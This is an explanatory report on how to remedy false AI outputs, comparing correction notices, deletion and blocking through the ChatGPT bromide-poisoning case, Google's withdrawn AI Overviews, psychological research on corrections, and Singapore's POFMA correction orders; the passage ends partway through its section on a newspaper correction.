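# Correction notices or deletion: how to remedy false outputs from AI systems

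## What is a correction notice, and how does it differ from deletion?

A correction notice states that a particular claim is false and usually gives the truth. Its author attaches it to the claim or sends it to people who have seen the claim. Deletion removes the claim itself. Newspapers, scientific journals, social media platforms and governments use both remedies. The makers of AI systems now face the same choice, since chatbots, search summaries and image generators produce false material along with much that is true. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day send ChatGPT a health-related prompt (Gizmodo, *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews*, 2026). If one in ten thousand of those people got a dangerously wrong answer, that would be 4,000 people a day.

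A medical case illustrates the choice between a correction notice and deletion. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride. He found advice only about cutting down on sodium, and decided to cut out chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He then came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. The diagnosis was bromide poisoning. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, while the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital, and was well and off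 medication two weeks after he left.

Nobody knows what ChatGPT's answer was, because the doctors never saw the conversation. The man remembered reading that bromide can take the place of chloride, and the doctors thought the answer probably concerned some other use, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning. So the original answer may have been correct about chemistry and wrong only as an answer to the question the man had in mind. Later accounts are more definite. In chatbot guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a footnote describes the chatbot as "recommending" the swap. In Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, the chatbot "suggested" it. Either word may be right, but anyone writing a correction would need the missing conversation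 to know what the error was.

A message at some point in those three months telling him to stop and see a doctor would have helped him. Bromide poisoning can be completely reversible once the patient stops taking bromide and gets treatment, so even a late message would have been worth sending. But OpenAI would have had to discover that the answer was dangerous, identify who had received it, and contact them. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that when a reporter asked about the case, a company spokesperson pointed to its terms of use, which warn users not to rely on the output as their sole source and rule out using the service to diagnose or treat illness. This general caution, given to everyone in advance about every answer, isn't a correction because it doesn't identify which answer was wrong.

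The Singapore guidelines mostly recommend more of the same kind of caution, in a better form. IMDA published them on 20 July 2026 and calls them among the first such guidelines in the world, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore new transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots* (2026). The voluntary guidelines encourage companies to publish a "chatbot info card" covering what the chatbot can do, how reliable it is, how the company handles data and how users can report problems. IMDA also suggests that companies explain how they will investigate a report and keep users informed of the outcome. The guidelines do not provide for contacting other people who got the same bad answer.

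A message to the original patient would not have helped people who asked ChatGPT the same question later. After the case became public, the news site 404 Media tried to replicate the man's conversation. Futurism's *Bro Moment* reports that ChatGPT again offered sodium bromide as a substitute for chloride, asked for more context, and gave no warning. Later users needed a different answer, or the same answer with a warning.

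Suppose the man had pasted the answer he received into a forum about low-salt diets, though nothing suggests that he did. OpenAI could then have messaged him and fixed its model, but people reading the forum would still have found the advice there.

### The remedies

The table groups the remedies by whom they help. The appended notice and the follow-up message are both correction notices. An appended notice appears beside the false output, while a follow-up message is sent to the people who saw it.

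| Remedy | What it does | Help for people already exposed | Help for people yet to be exposed | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appended notice | Attaches a correction to the false item | Only if they come back to the item | Yes, if they read it | The item, with its correction |
| Follow-up message | Sends a correction to people who received the item | Yes, if it reaches them | None | The item, and whatever produced it |
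| Provenance label | Marks how someone made the content, for example with AI | Only if they come back to the item | They learn its origin, not whether it is true | The item and its claims |
| Retraction | Formally withdraws a claim or paper | Only if they come back or hear of it | Yes, wherever the mark appears | Usually the original, marked |
| Deletion | Removes the item from where it was published or stored | None | Yes, at that location | Copies, and beliefs people already hold |
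| Blocking | Stops people from reaching an item or service, or a model from producing an output | None | Yes, unless they get round it | The item, or the model's ability to produce it |
| Output filter | Hides certain words, names or answers by a rule outside the model | None | Yes, for whatever the rule catches | The model, unchanged |

Scholarly publishers distinguish between retracting an article and deleting it. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a set of recommended practices from an American standards body, treats retraction as a way of alerting readers that they cannot rely on an article's findings. The publisher announces it in a separate notice. Removal, which is rarer, deletes the full text but keeps the metadata (the catalogue record of title, authors and so on). NISO reserves it for cases such as a court order, a breach of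 privacy or a risk to public health. *Ethical Guidelines for Article Retractions*, from the publishing service JAMS, likewise recommends that retracted papers stay online with a clear mark, and that if a publisher does remove one, the notice should explain why. When an ordinary web page disappears, it usually leaves no notice or record, so a reader who saw it last month can't tell whether the owner found an error or was just tidying up.

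A provenance label tells readers where content came from, but it doesn't correct errors in that content. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US standards institute, notes that authentic content can still mislead. For example, a reader who sees proof that a photograph is genuine may trust it more than it deserves when it appears in the wrong context. Plenty of AI-generated text, meanwhile, is accurate. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced that from 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act would require clear labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text about matters of public interest, and would require companies to inform people when they are dealing with a chatbot. A label would have told the bromide patient nothing new, because he already knew he was dealing with a chatbot.

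Google's removal of some AI Overviews in January 2026 is a clear example of blocking. The Guardian had found that these summaries, which appear above Google's search results, listed normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that the ranges vary with age, sex and ethnicity. A person with serious liver disease could have concluded that they were healthy. Google stopped showing summaries for two of the searches and showed excerpts from ordinary results instead. But Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports that a search for "lft reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test) still brought up the same incorrect summary. TechSpot reported that other summaries the Guardian's experts had criticised, on cancer and mental health, also stayed up.

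A Google spokesperson also told Gizmodo that the company's clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate". If that's right, the fault lay in missing context, and adding a sentence or two might have served readers better than removing the summaries. Either way, someone who had read a summary the week before and cancelled a follow-up appointment can't have learned much from its removal.

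An output filter is a narrow form of blocking. In the bromide case, a company might write a rule that suppresses any answer containing the words "sodium bromide". The rule would be quick to install, but it would also block answers to a chemistry student's questions about the compound, and it would miss an answer that used only the formula NaBr.

### Private chats, public pages and copies

The available remedies depend on where the output ended up. An answer in a private chat has no public page, so the company could attach a notice only to the user's own chat history, which he may never reopen. There is also no single false text to annotate. Eichenberger and colleagues point out that each response is unique and builds on what the user typed before, so a thousand people who asked about salt may have received a thousand different answers, some of them harmless. A company that keeps its logs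 could in principle search them for the bad answers and write to the people who received them, but it would miss users who deleted the conversation if it had kept no copy.

A public post or page is much easier to deal with because it has an address, people return to it, and its host can annotate it, take it down or restrict access to it. An AI search summary falls in between because anyone can call it up by typing the right words, but it has no fixed page of its own where a correction could stay.

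Copies are even harder to remedy, because the people who hold them usually didn't make the mistake. A screenshot of a chatbot's answer has no link to the original, and a notice later added to the original will not appear on it. Copies can also get back into AI systems. TechSpot mentions a finding that over 10% of Google's AI Overviews cite AI-generated content.

Some provenance labels have the advantage of travelling with the content. A digital watermark is embedded in the pixels or words themselves, and NIST considers a robust hidden one unlikely to be lost as an image moves between platforms. NIST also suggests that AI companies could store everything their models generate and check whether a given item closely matches a stored one, though it adds that researchers have not studied the idea much. Such a system could in theory help someone find copies of a false answer, but it would not settle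 who has the power to correct them.

### Harms that do not depend on belief

In the cases so far, the harm has come from someone believing something false. A correction can help by changing that belief, but some of the worst AI outputs cause harm even when nobody believes them.

Some harmful outputs have to be deleted or blocked, however well corrections turn out to work. A caption saying that a fabricated sexual image of a real person is fake may stop viewers from believing it is real, but the person is still humiliated, and everyone who reads the caption also sees the image. If a chatbot gives out someone's home address, there is nothing to correct, because the problem is that the information is true. Instructions for making a weapon are more dangerous the more accurate they are, so correcting an error in them would make matters worse.

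Fraud is a mixed case. A cloned voice that persuades an employee to transfer money works entirely through false belief, but the belief only has to last until the money is gone. If the same voice gets past a bank's voice-recognition system, no person has held a false belief. False accusations are also mixed, because a correction may restore the victim's standing with people who read it without undoing the distress or bringing back a lost job.

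NIST draws a related distinction between harms that fall on particular individuals, as with intimate images, and harms that spread thinly across society, as with disinformation. The two distinctions only partly overlap. The bromide patient, for example, suffered a concentrated, physical harm that came about entirely through something he believed.

### How researchers measure a change in belief

When a false output causes harm because people believe it, researchers can test whether a correction works. In a hypothetical experiment with invented numbers, 400 people read the false claim that sodium bromide is a safe substitute for table salt and rate how likely it is to be true, from 0 to 100. Their average rating is 66. The researchers then randomly assign half of them to read a correction notice and the other half, the control group, to read something unrelated. When everyone rates the claim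 again, the average is 48 among those who read the correction and 60 in the control group.

The corrected group fell by 18 points, and the notice accounts for 12 of them. The control group fell by 6 without any correction, perhaps because people thought harder the second time.

Whether 12 points is a lot depends on how widely people differ to begin with, and on the scale, which varies from one experiment to the next. Researchers therefore often convert the difference into a standardised effect size. The usual one is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out individual ratings are:

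$$d = \frac{M_{\text{control}} - M_{\text{corrected}}}{SD}$$

Here *SD* is the standard deviation of the two groups pooled together. If it is 24 points, *d* = (60 − 48)/24 = 0.5. By a common rule of thumb 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. More concretely, if the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that about 69% of the corrected group believe the claim less than the average person in the control group does. With no effect it would be 50%. (Some researchers subtract the other way round, so that a successful correction has a negative *d*.)

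The statistic *d* does not measure how much false belief remains. Suppose a third group never saw the claim and rates it at 30. The falsehood then raised belief by 30 points, from 30 to 60, and the correction removed 12 of those points, or 40%. Deleting the claim before anyone read it would have prevented the whole increase, but deleting it afterwards would have reversed none of it. A correction's average effect also depends on its reach, the share of people exposed to a falsehood who also see its correction. Everyone in the corrected group read the notice because the researchers showed it to them. If only one exposed person in ten saw it in ordinary life, the average improvement across everyone exposed would be 1.2 points.

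A belief rating is also only one thing a researcher might measure. A person can accept that a claim is false and still rely on it when reasoning about something else, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Someone might rate the bromide claim as false and, a week later, put bromide on the shopping list when planning a chloride-free diet. People also share things they doubt because they find them funny or infuriating, and don't share much of what they believe. A notice could make people less willing to share a post while barely changing what they think of it, so an experiment that measured only sharing can't show whether they stopped believing it.

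## Do corrections change what people believe?

Corrections usually reduce false belief modestly, and some of it normally remains. Psychologists have studied the question since the 1980s, mostly with falsehoods written by people rather than by AI systems. Many of their experiments use a story about a warehouse fire.

### The warehouse fire

In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave 81 students a booklet of short reports on a fire investigation. In most versions, an early report said that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. Some students later read that this was a mistake and the closet had been empty. After a ten-minute break, the students answered questions that the reports had left open, such as what could have caused the explosions. A coder counted the answers that pointed to carelessly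 stored materials.

| What the students read | Average number of answers pointing to the stored materials |
|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty", then signs of arson | 2.60 |
| Closet empty from the start, and signs of arson | 2.10 |

(The last figure isn't zero because the coder also counted answers that blamed carelessness in general.)

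The correction alone had almost no effect, although 95% of the students who received it could recall it afterwards. When the booklet also mentioned gasoline-soaked rags, which suggested arson, the correction removed about three quarters of the difference between the top and bottom rows. Even then, students mentioned the paint and gas directly nearly as often as those who had read no correction.

This is the continued influence effect, and people's answers to a direct question may not reveal it. In a companion experiment with 61 students, Johnson and Seifert also asked what was responsible for the fire, and only 13% named the paint and gas. Yet somewhere in their answers, most of the students referred to these materials as if they had been present.

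Late correction doesn't seem to cause the effect. In the fuller journal version, *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), students who received the correction immediately drew as many false inferences as those who received it later in the story.

A bare correction worked better than it had in Michigan when Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, ran the fire story online with 78 Americans. The correction clearly reduced references to the paint and gas. They couldn't tell whether adding the arson explanation helped further, and the two groups, of 21 and 25 people, were too small to detect a moderate difference. Across the literature, they write, people who read a correction still use the falsehood more than people who never saw it, and usually (not always) less than people who saw the falsehood without a correction.

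### Why the falsehood survives

One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap. Readers of the fire story use the paint and gas to explain the explosions and the toxic fumes. Without the paint and gas, they have no cause for the explosions. According to *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* (2025), a review of research on misinformation, people often prefer a complete but wrong account to an incomplete one. This fits the arson result and another result from the 61 students. Some of them read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. Most of these students remembered this when asked but made little use of it, because it explained nothing about the fire.

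The other explanation concerns retrieval from memory. A person may store both the claim and its correction, but the claim comes to mind automatically, while remembering that it was false takes effort. People also tend to judge statements they have met before as truer, which adds to the problem. On this view, the reader fails to recall the correction at the right moment and has no gap to fill.

Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tried to separate the retrieval explanation from the gap explanation. Their 435 participants read a report about a waterworks that shut down after fish died. The report blamed a company for dumping chemicals, then withdrew the accusation. The sources were either credible journalists or less credible bloggers. Some participants learned which type of source made each statement before reading it, and others learned afterwards,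 but well before the final questions. If the effect arises at retrieval, learning about a source late should still change people's answers, but it did not. Credibility mattered only when readers knew about it while forming their account of events, which favours the gap explanation. Some other results did not fit that explanation by itself, and the two explanations are compatible.

The two explanations suggest different corrections. If the problem is retrieval, the correction should be memorable and repeated, and if the problem is a gap, the correction should fill it. A notice telling the bromide patient only that sodium bromide is unsafe would have left him looking for another substitute for chloride. A better notice would have added that the body needs chloride, which would have removed his reason to look for a substitute.

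The effects of a false accusation may be easier to undo than those of a false claim about what caused an event. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) describes the evidence on retracted allegations as mixed, with some studies finding a lasting effect on impressions of the accused person and others finding none. One possible reason for finding no effect is that experimenters often place the allegation among unrelated facts about someone, so nothing else the reader believes about that person depends on it. Real accusations tend to be part of a story, so their effects may be harder to undo than those in the experiments.

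### How large is the average effect?

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have produced very different estimates. In 2017 Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues estimated the effect of debunking at between *d* = 1.14 and *d* = 1.33, which is very large. In 2018 Walter and Murphy found a correlation of 0.35, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.75. In 2023 Chan and Dolores Albarracín pooled 245 results from 75 studies of corrections about science and concluded that debunking was unsuccessful on average. After fixing some coding errors, they estimated the effect at *d* = 0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

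The trouble with the 2023 figure is that it averages two different kinds of result. In the invented bromide experiment of the previous section, a false claim raised belief by 30 points and a correction removed 12 of them, leaving 18. Some researchers report the amount removed and others the amount left. Chan and Albarracín counted amounts removed as positive and amounts left as negative, then averaged them all. For the bromide example that gives −3, as if the correction had made people slightly more wrong. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to averaging the weight a dieter lost with the weight the dieter failed to lose. When Simmons separated the two kinds of result, the amount removed was *d* = 0.48 and the amount left was *d* = 0.39. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, made the same objection and complained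 that about a third of the papers they checked had cited the meta-analysis as evidence that corrections do little or nothing.

Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended the method. By "debunking" they meant eliminating a false belief, not just weakening it, so a score of zero meant that a correction had removed as much of the belief as it left. By their count, only six of 52 papers had misread them. The relevant figure for whether corrections help is their estimate of the effect of correction by itself, *d* = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). If beliefs follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who saw a correction believe the claim less than the average person who didn't.

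The remaining belief is harder to estimate. If Simmons's two figures came from the same experiments, corrections would have removed about 55% of the added belief and left 45%. But only 28% of the experiments measured both, so "roughly half" is a guess. Simmons advises against citing any of these averages because the underlying studies are too different. The 0.39 figure may also be too high, because Chan and Albarracin found that weak correction effects were missing from the literature in a pattern that suggests researchers don't publish their failures.

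Effects outside the laboratory are probably even smaller. A 2020 meta-analysis by Walter and colleagues found that the effects of fact-checking become negligible the more closely experiments resemble real life.

Still, the experts' conclusions differ less than their numerical results. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) conclude that debunking generally reduces misperceptions without eliminating them. Its seven authors include both Albarracín and Briony Swire-Thompson, one of the critics who wrote with Butler.

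### Can a correction make things worse?

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a "backfire effect", in which a correction strengthened the belief it was meant to weaken, and for several years many people feared that corrections could do this. In their best-known case, American conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to think that it had them. If this were common, leaving a falsehood up with a notice attached would be a bad idea, at least on political subjects.

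Backfire effects are uncommon. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French paper on how people respond to fake news, contrasts the 2010 result with several later meta-analyses in which fact-checking helped overall. Van der Linden and colleagues call backfire effects "fairly rare". People do interpret evidence in favour of their own side, but this usually makes them change their beliefs less than they should, and seldom in the wrong direction.

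*Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* (2025) reports that reminding people of a falsehood can help when correcting it, presumably because they then know what the correction is about. There had been a worry that corrections might spread falsehoods, since they normally have to repeat them and repetition makes statements seem truer, but the paper reports that later studies failed to replicate this kind of backfire. The consensus statement recommends repeating a falsehood only to correct it, briefly, and with the correction more prominent.

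A more plausible risk is that corrections also make people doubt true things. *Fact-check? True!* (2026) cites survey experiments by Hoes and colleagues in which fact-checking and media-literacy lessons reduced belief in false information but also in facts. Fact-checkers could offset some of this by confirming true claims, which they rarely do. The size of the problem is disputed. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that participants may become too sceptical simply because researchers show them more false items than true ones. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) also mentions studies in which erroneous warnings reduced trust in accurate content.

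### A short comment and a full debriefing

Two experiments with false stories about COVID-19 show how much the average conceals.

Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, showed nine real Facebook posts, six of them false, to 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. One group saw the posts without comments. A second saw them with a brief correction from another user on four of the false posts, and a third saw the same corrections with a link to a news organisation's fact-check and a preview of its headline. Everyone rated how accurate the claims were and how likely they were to share the posts, on scales from 0 to 3.

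The comments lowered belief and willingness to share by about 5 to 12% in Brazil and India. In the United Kingdom the reductions ranged from 1 to 8%, and none was statistically significant. Only the Indian results for comments with a link were significant in the main analysis, though a less conservative method also made three of the Brazilian results significant. The differences between the countries could be due to chance. Adding a link made no significant difference. Correcting some posts had no detectable effect on belief in the others, true or false.

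Researchers who show people fake news have an ethical duty to correct it afterwards. *Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023), the second experiment, tested whether such corrections succeed. Readers of an Irish news site each saw two invented stories, for example that chilli peppers might help combat the virus. At the end of the session, the researchers showed them each fake story again, said they had made it up, and gave true information on the same subject. Among the 1,547 readers who returned a week later, the average rating of the fake stories' truth had fallen from 28.9 to 20.6 out of 100. The rate of false memories, in which people claimed to recall the invented event from somewhere outside the study, had fallen from 12% to 7.25%.

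That is a drop of 29% in rated truth, which looks far better than the result from the short comments, but the corrections probably didn't cause all of it. The follow-up included two fake stories that each person had never seen, and these scored 22.1, against 18.9 for the debunked stories. So most of the fall also occurred for stories that nobody had corrected, presumably because people had learned to be suspicious of this research team. The comparison may understate the effect of the debriefing, since familiarity could otherwise have made the repeated stories seem truer. The study had no control group that went without a debriefing, because the researchers were unwilling to leave people misinformed during a pandemic. The people who returned had volunteered their email addresses, so they may have been unusually interested.

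Even so, there are good reasons to expect a debriefing to do more than a comment:

- It was longer and gave the true state of affairs, whereas the comments were short, and people couldn't click through to the fact-checks.
- It had people's attention. The debriefing dealt with one story at a time after the task was over, while a comment sat under a post that people were already busy rating.
- The correction came from the people who had invented the story, and nobody was better placed to know that it was false.

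Starting belief matters too, but it explains the differences between countries better than the difference between the two experiments. The percentages that Altay and colleagues report imply an average starting rating of about 0.85 out of 3 in the United Kingdom and nearly 1.5 in Brazil and India. British participants mostly disbelieved the posts already, so a correction had little belief to reduce. The Irish readers were about as sceptical, starting at 29% of the way up their scale, but their ratings still fell.

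Even repeated debriefing did not persuade everyone. One fake story linked the developers of Ireland's contact-tracing app to Cambridge Analytica, a firm notorious for misusing Facebook data. After a second debriefing, 22% of participants still said they believed it.

### Wording, source and timing

The best-supported advice is to explain why the claim is wrong and what is true instead. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a co-author of the 2017 meta-analysis, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation* that simply calling a claim false is "largely ineffective". The explanation has to be about the subject, because the experiments in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (2022) found no added benefit from explaining how the falsehood arose. Explaining how an AI model made a mistake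 might therefore add little to a correction's effect on belief.

The evidence on whether corrections work better when they come from trusted sources is mixed. The consensus statement recommends using such sources, and in the waterworks experiment a credible source made a retraction more effective, provided that readers knew beforehand who the source was. But Altay and colleagues cite an experiment in which corrections from the World Health Organization and from anonymous Facebook users had similar effects, and they think content generally matters more than the source. Corrections also seem to work about equally well whether they appear to come from an algorithm or from another user, which is relevant to whether a chatbot could deliver them.

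Tone and layout appear to matter little. Van der Linden and colleagues report that rude, friendly and neutral corrections work equally well, and that it makes no difference whether the falsehood or the fact comes first. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion. Getting people to engage with a correction at all matters most.

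Warning people before they see a false claim can help if the warning is specific. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people relied less on a retracted claim if they had first read a detailed explanation of the continued influence effect. General warnings do worse. Greene and Murphy showed some participants public-health messages advising them to think carefully about the stories they read, and the messages had no effect. A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is also a general warning.

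There is less agreement about "prebunking", which means refuting a falsehood before people encounter it, or teaching them in advance a common trick behind such falsehoods. The consensus statement calls it the first line of defence and cites a review in which it worked better than later correction against conspiracy theories. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (Siebert and Siebert, 2023) describes an experiment on misleading arguments in which the same material worked better when shown afterwards than beforehand. Prebunking a particular claim also requires someone to know what the falsehood will be, which is difficult when a chatbot invents a new one for a single user. If the correction and the claim appear together, the consensus statement advises making the correction prominent enough for people to take it in.

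The effect of a correction fades as people forget it, or forget that its source was a good one, and the old belief partly returns. How fast this happens is uncertain because few studies follow people for long. The debriefing still showed a benefit after a week, and van der Linden and colleagues, who recommend repeating corrections, cite a study in which some of a correction's effect lasted up to two years. A single follow-up message is therefore likely to do some lasting good, but less than it appears to do on the day.

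### When belief changes and nothing else does

A person can accept a correction and still keep the opinion that the falsehood supported. Suppose a voter hears that a candidate took a bribe and later learns that it never happened. If the voter already disliked the candidate's tax policy, the correction may restore the candidate's reputation for honesty without winning the vote, because the false story may never have been the deciding reason.

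According to van der Linden and colleagues, misinformation typically has very large effects on belief, modest effects on attitudes and small effects on what people intend to do, so there is often little change in intentions for a correction to undo. In the original Irish study, reading the contact-tracing story reduced people's intention to download the app by about 5%, and even a fully effective correction could not recover more than that.

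A false claim can create an opinion that lasts after the claim is retracted. People think up their own reasons why the claim might be true, and those reasons still seem good once it is gone. Siebert and Siebert (2024), in *Enhancing misinformation correction*, had 876 young adults in Britain read a fabricated article saying that companies with remote workers are more productive. After the researchers retracted the article, 364 of the participants still held an opinion that it had biased, since arguments for working at home are easy to think of. Giving these people evidence against the claim helped, as did teaching them about the tendency to keep such opinions, and doing both worked best.

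This makes practical advice a more promising target for correction than political claims. The bromide patient's decision depended on a belief that he could safely replace table salt with sodium bromide, and he had no partisan reason to hold on to that belief. But van der Linden and colleagues warn that even in health, correcting a belief may not be enough to change behaviour, and they recommend combining correction with methods such as counselling and incentives.

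## How do Singapore's correction orders work?

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), in force since 2 October 2019, lets ministers decide what is false and order a correction notice. The false statement usually stays up with the notice attached. Researchers who test corrections choose the false claims and can make sure that people see the correction, but a government has to settle who decides what is false and get the notice to readers.

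### From a false claim to a notice

The Act's main order is the Correction Direction. A minister can issue one if someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and a correction would be in the public interest.

Both conditions are broad. The *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2019) covers false statements that are merely misleading or only partly wrong, including those that may be false because of their context. A statement counts as one of fact if a reasonable person would take it that way. A correction is in the public interest if it is "necessary or expedient" for purposes such as protecting security or public health, preserving friendly relations with other countries, and preventing influence on an election result, hatred between groups, or a loss of public confidence in the government and other public bodies.

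The minister identifies the false statement and instructs the POFMA Office, which has to carry out the instruction. After that, things move quickly. The judgment in Singapore Court of Appeal's *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v Attorney-General and another appeal* (2021) recounts what happened to the Singapore Democratic Party (SDP), an opposition party that had complained about foreigners displacing local professionals. On 14 December 2019 the party received three Correction Directions, on the authority of the Minister for Manpower, for an article and two Facebook posts. It had until 4 p.m. the next day to put a notice at the top of each. The government supplied the wording. The notice on the article stated that the post contained a false statement of fact, continued "There is no rising trend of local PMET retrenchment", and linked to a government page. ("PMET" stands for professionals, managers,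 executives and technicians, and retrenchment means layoffs.)

The SDP complied, then asked the minister on 3 January 2020 to cancel the orders. The minister refused three days later. The party appealed to the High Court on 8 January and lost on 5 February. A further appeal ended in October 2021, almost 22 months after the notices went up.

Recipients may edit the original and dispute the notice on the same page. People who delete their posts must still insert a link to the government's clarification, according to The Straits Times' *Pofma orders issued to The Online Citizen, YouTube channel*. An individual who refuses to comply without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$20,000, up to a year in jail, or both (Kok, 2024, *Anti-death penalty activist faces Pofma Office probe for defying correction order*).

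### Corrections first, blocking in reserve

Other orders under the Act go to platforms and internet providers. The table gives the number of each type of order up to 1 July 2026, taken from the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026). A "prescribed" platform is one the government has named in regulations.

| Order | Who receives it | What it requires | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
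| Correction Direction | Whoever communicated the falsehood | Publish a correction notice | 146 |
| Targeted Correction Direction | The platform that carried the falsehood | Show a notice to users who access it | 39 |
| General Correction Direction | Prescribed platforms, newspapers, broadcasters or telecoms companies | Show a notice to all their users or readers in Singapore | 5 |
| Stop Communication Direction | Whoever communicated the falsehood | Stop communicating it, which may mean taking it down | 0 |
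| Disabling Direction | The platform that carried the falsehood | Cut off access to it in Singapore | 0 |
| Account Restriction Direction | Prescribed platforms | Restrict bots or fake accounts | 0 |
| Access Blocking Order | Internet access providers | Block a site or page that contains falsehoods, for example after its owner ignores a direction | 5 |
| Access Disabling Order | Platforms | Cut off a repeat offender's page that breaks its special conditions | 3 |

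These orders came from 92 cases. Of the 198 orders, 190 required corrections, or 96%. The government has never used its powers to make an author stop communicating a falsehood or to make a platform disable a particular false item. (The totals include four orders that it later cancelled or lifted.)

Singapore mainly uses blocking against people who don't comply with correction orders. *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed* (Goh, 2024) describes the usual sequence, based on a Straits Times review of every order up to June 2024. The falsehood's author first receives a Correction Direction. If no correction notice appears within about a day, the social media platform typically receives a Targeted Correction Direction and adds the notice itself. If the falsehood is on a website, internet providers may have to block the site. A site or page that has carried at least three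 different falsehoods within six months can become a "Declared Online Location", which must warn its visitors and may not earn money. If it gives no warning, a platform may have to cut off access to it.

Some people avoid an order by apologising or correcting their posts. In October 2021 the Ministry of Home Affairs said it had written to eight people and a Facebook page that had misrepresented a minister's words in Parliament. Eight of the nine apologised or corrected their posts, and only the activist Jolovan Wham received a Correction Direction.

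Blocking a whole page removes any true statements on it along with the false one. In February 2020 the government ordered Facebook to block Singapore users from the whole page of the States Times Review, whose manager, Alex Tan, received the most POFMA orders in Goh's count. Facebook complied but called the order disproportionate.

Prosecutions are rarer still. In April 2026 prosecutors charged the activist Kokila Annamalai with ignoring a Correction Direction, and she is believed to be only the second person charged under the Act, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore activist Kokila Annamalai charged under POFMA over refusal to comply* (2026). POFMA Office's *Woman to be charged with an offence* (2026) says her posts claimed that the government schedules executions arbitrarily and that the state doesn't bear the legal burden of proving a drug trafficking charge. CNA's *Activist Kokila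 Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* (2026) describes the case, which went to court in October, as the first such trial.

### People who saw the falsehood before the order

A notice attached to a post does little for people who have already read the post and don't return to it. Goh reports an average of 6.25 days between a post and the order against it. The most common gap was one day, and the longest, excluding outliers, was 40 days, for a blog post about COVID-19 vaccines. For example, if 10,000 people in Singapore watch a false video before the order and 1,000 watch it afterwards, the notice reaches at most 1,000 of the 11,000 viewers, or 9%, plus any earlier viewers who come back.

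A Targeted Correction Direction normally makes a platform show the notice to people who open the falsehood after a specified time. Under section 21(2)(b) of the Act, which LawPlayer's *Targeted Correction Direction* reproduces in full, the direction may also require a prescribed platform to send the notice to everyone in Singapore "that it knows had accessed" the falsehood before then. The platform has a deadline but can use any means, so an email or a phone notification would presumably do. In the example, the correction could then reach most of the other 10,000.

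The word "knows" matters because a video service whose users log in may have a list of who watched what, while a service that keeps no such records may know of nobody. The power applies only if the direction includes it, and it covers identical copies on the same service but not reworded versions or screenshots that people have posted elsewhere.

Removing a falsehood doesn't necessarily end a platform's duty to correct it. Section 21(2)(c) allows a direction to require a notice to specified users even if a prescribed platform disables access to the item while the direction is in force.

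Ministers appear to have used the power to notify past viewers, though it is unclear how often. Goh mentions platforms telling users that they had previously viewed clips containing false information, without naming the provision, and the official figures don't count such notices separately. (It is also uncertain whether the Act's definition of an internet intermediary, which concerns access to other people's material, covers a chatbot.)

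A General Correction Direction can reach people who have already seen a falsehood, even without records of who viewed it, because everyone who uses the service gets the notice, for example in a newsfeed. Many of these users will never have seen the falsehood. That drawback may be acceptable for a dangerous rumour that half the country has heard, but hardly for a post with 200 readers.

### A correction in the newspaper

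In March 2026 the government went further and required a correction to appear in a newspaper. The Online Citizen, a Taiwan-based site that covers Singapore, had published an opinion article on the reappointment of the Attorney-General, Lucien Wong. According to the Ministry of Law's *Issuance of Correction Direction* (2026), the site's editor, Terry Xu, and a company had to publish correction notices in The Straits Times, as well as on the site, an affiliated site called Heidoh, Facebook and Instagram.

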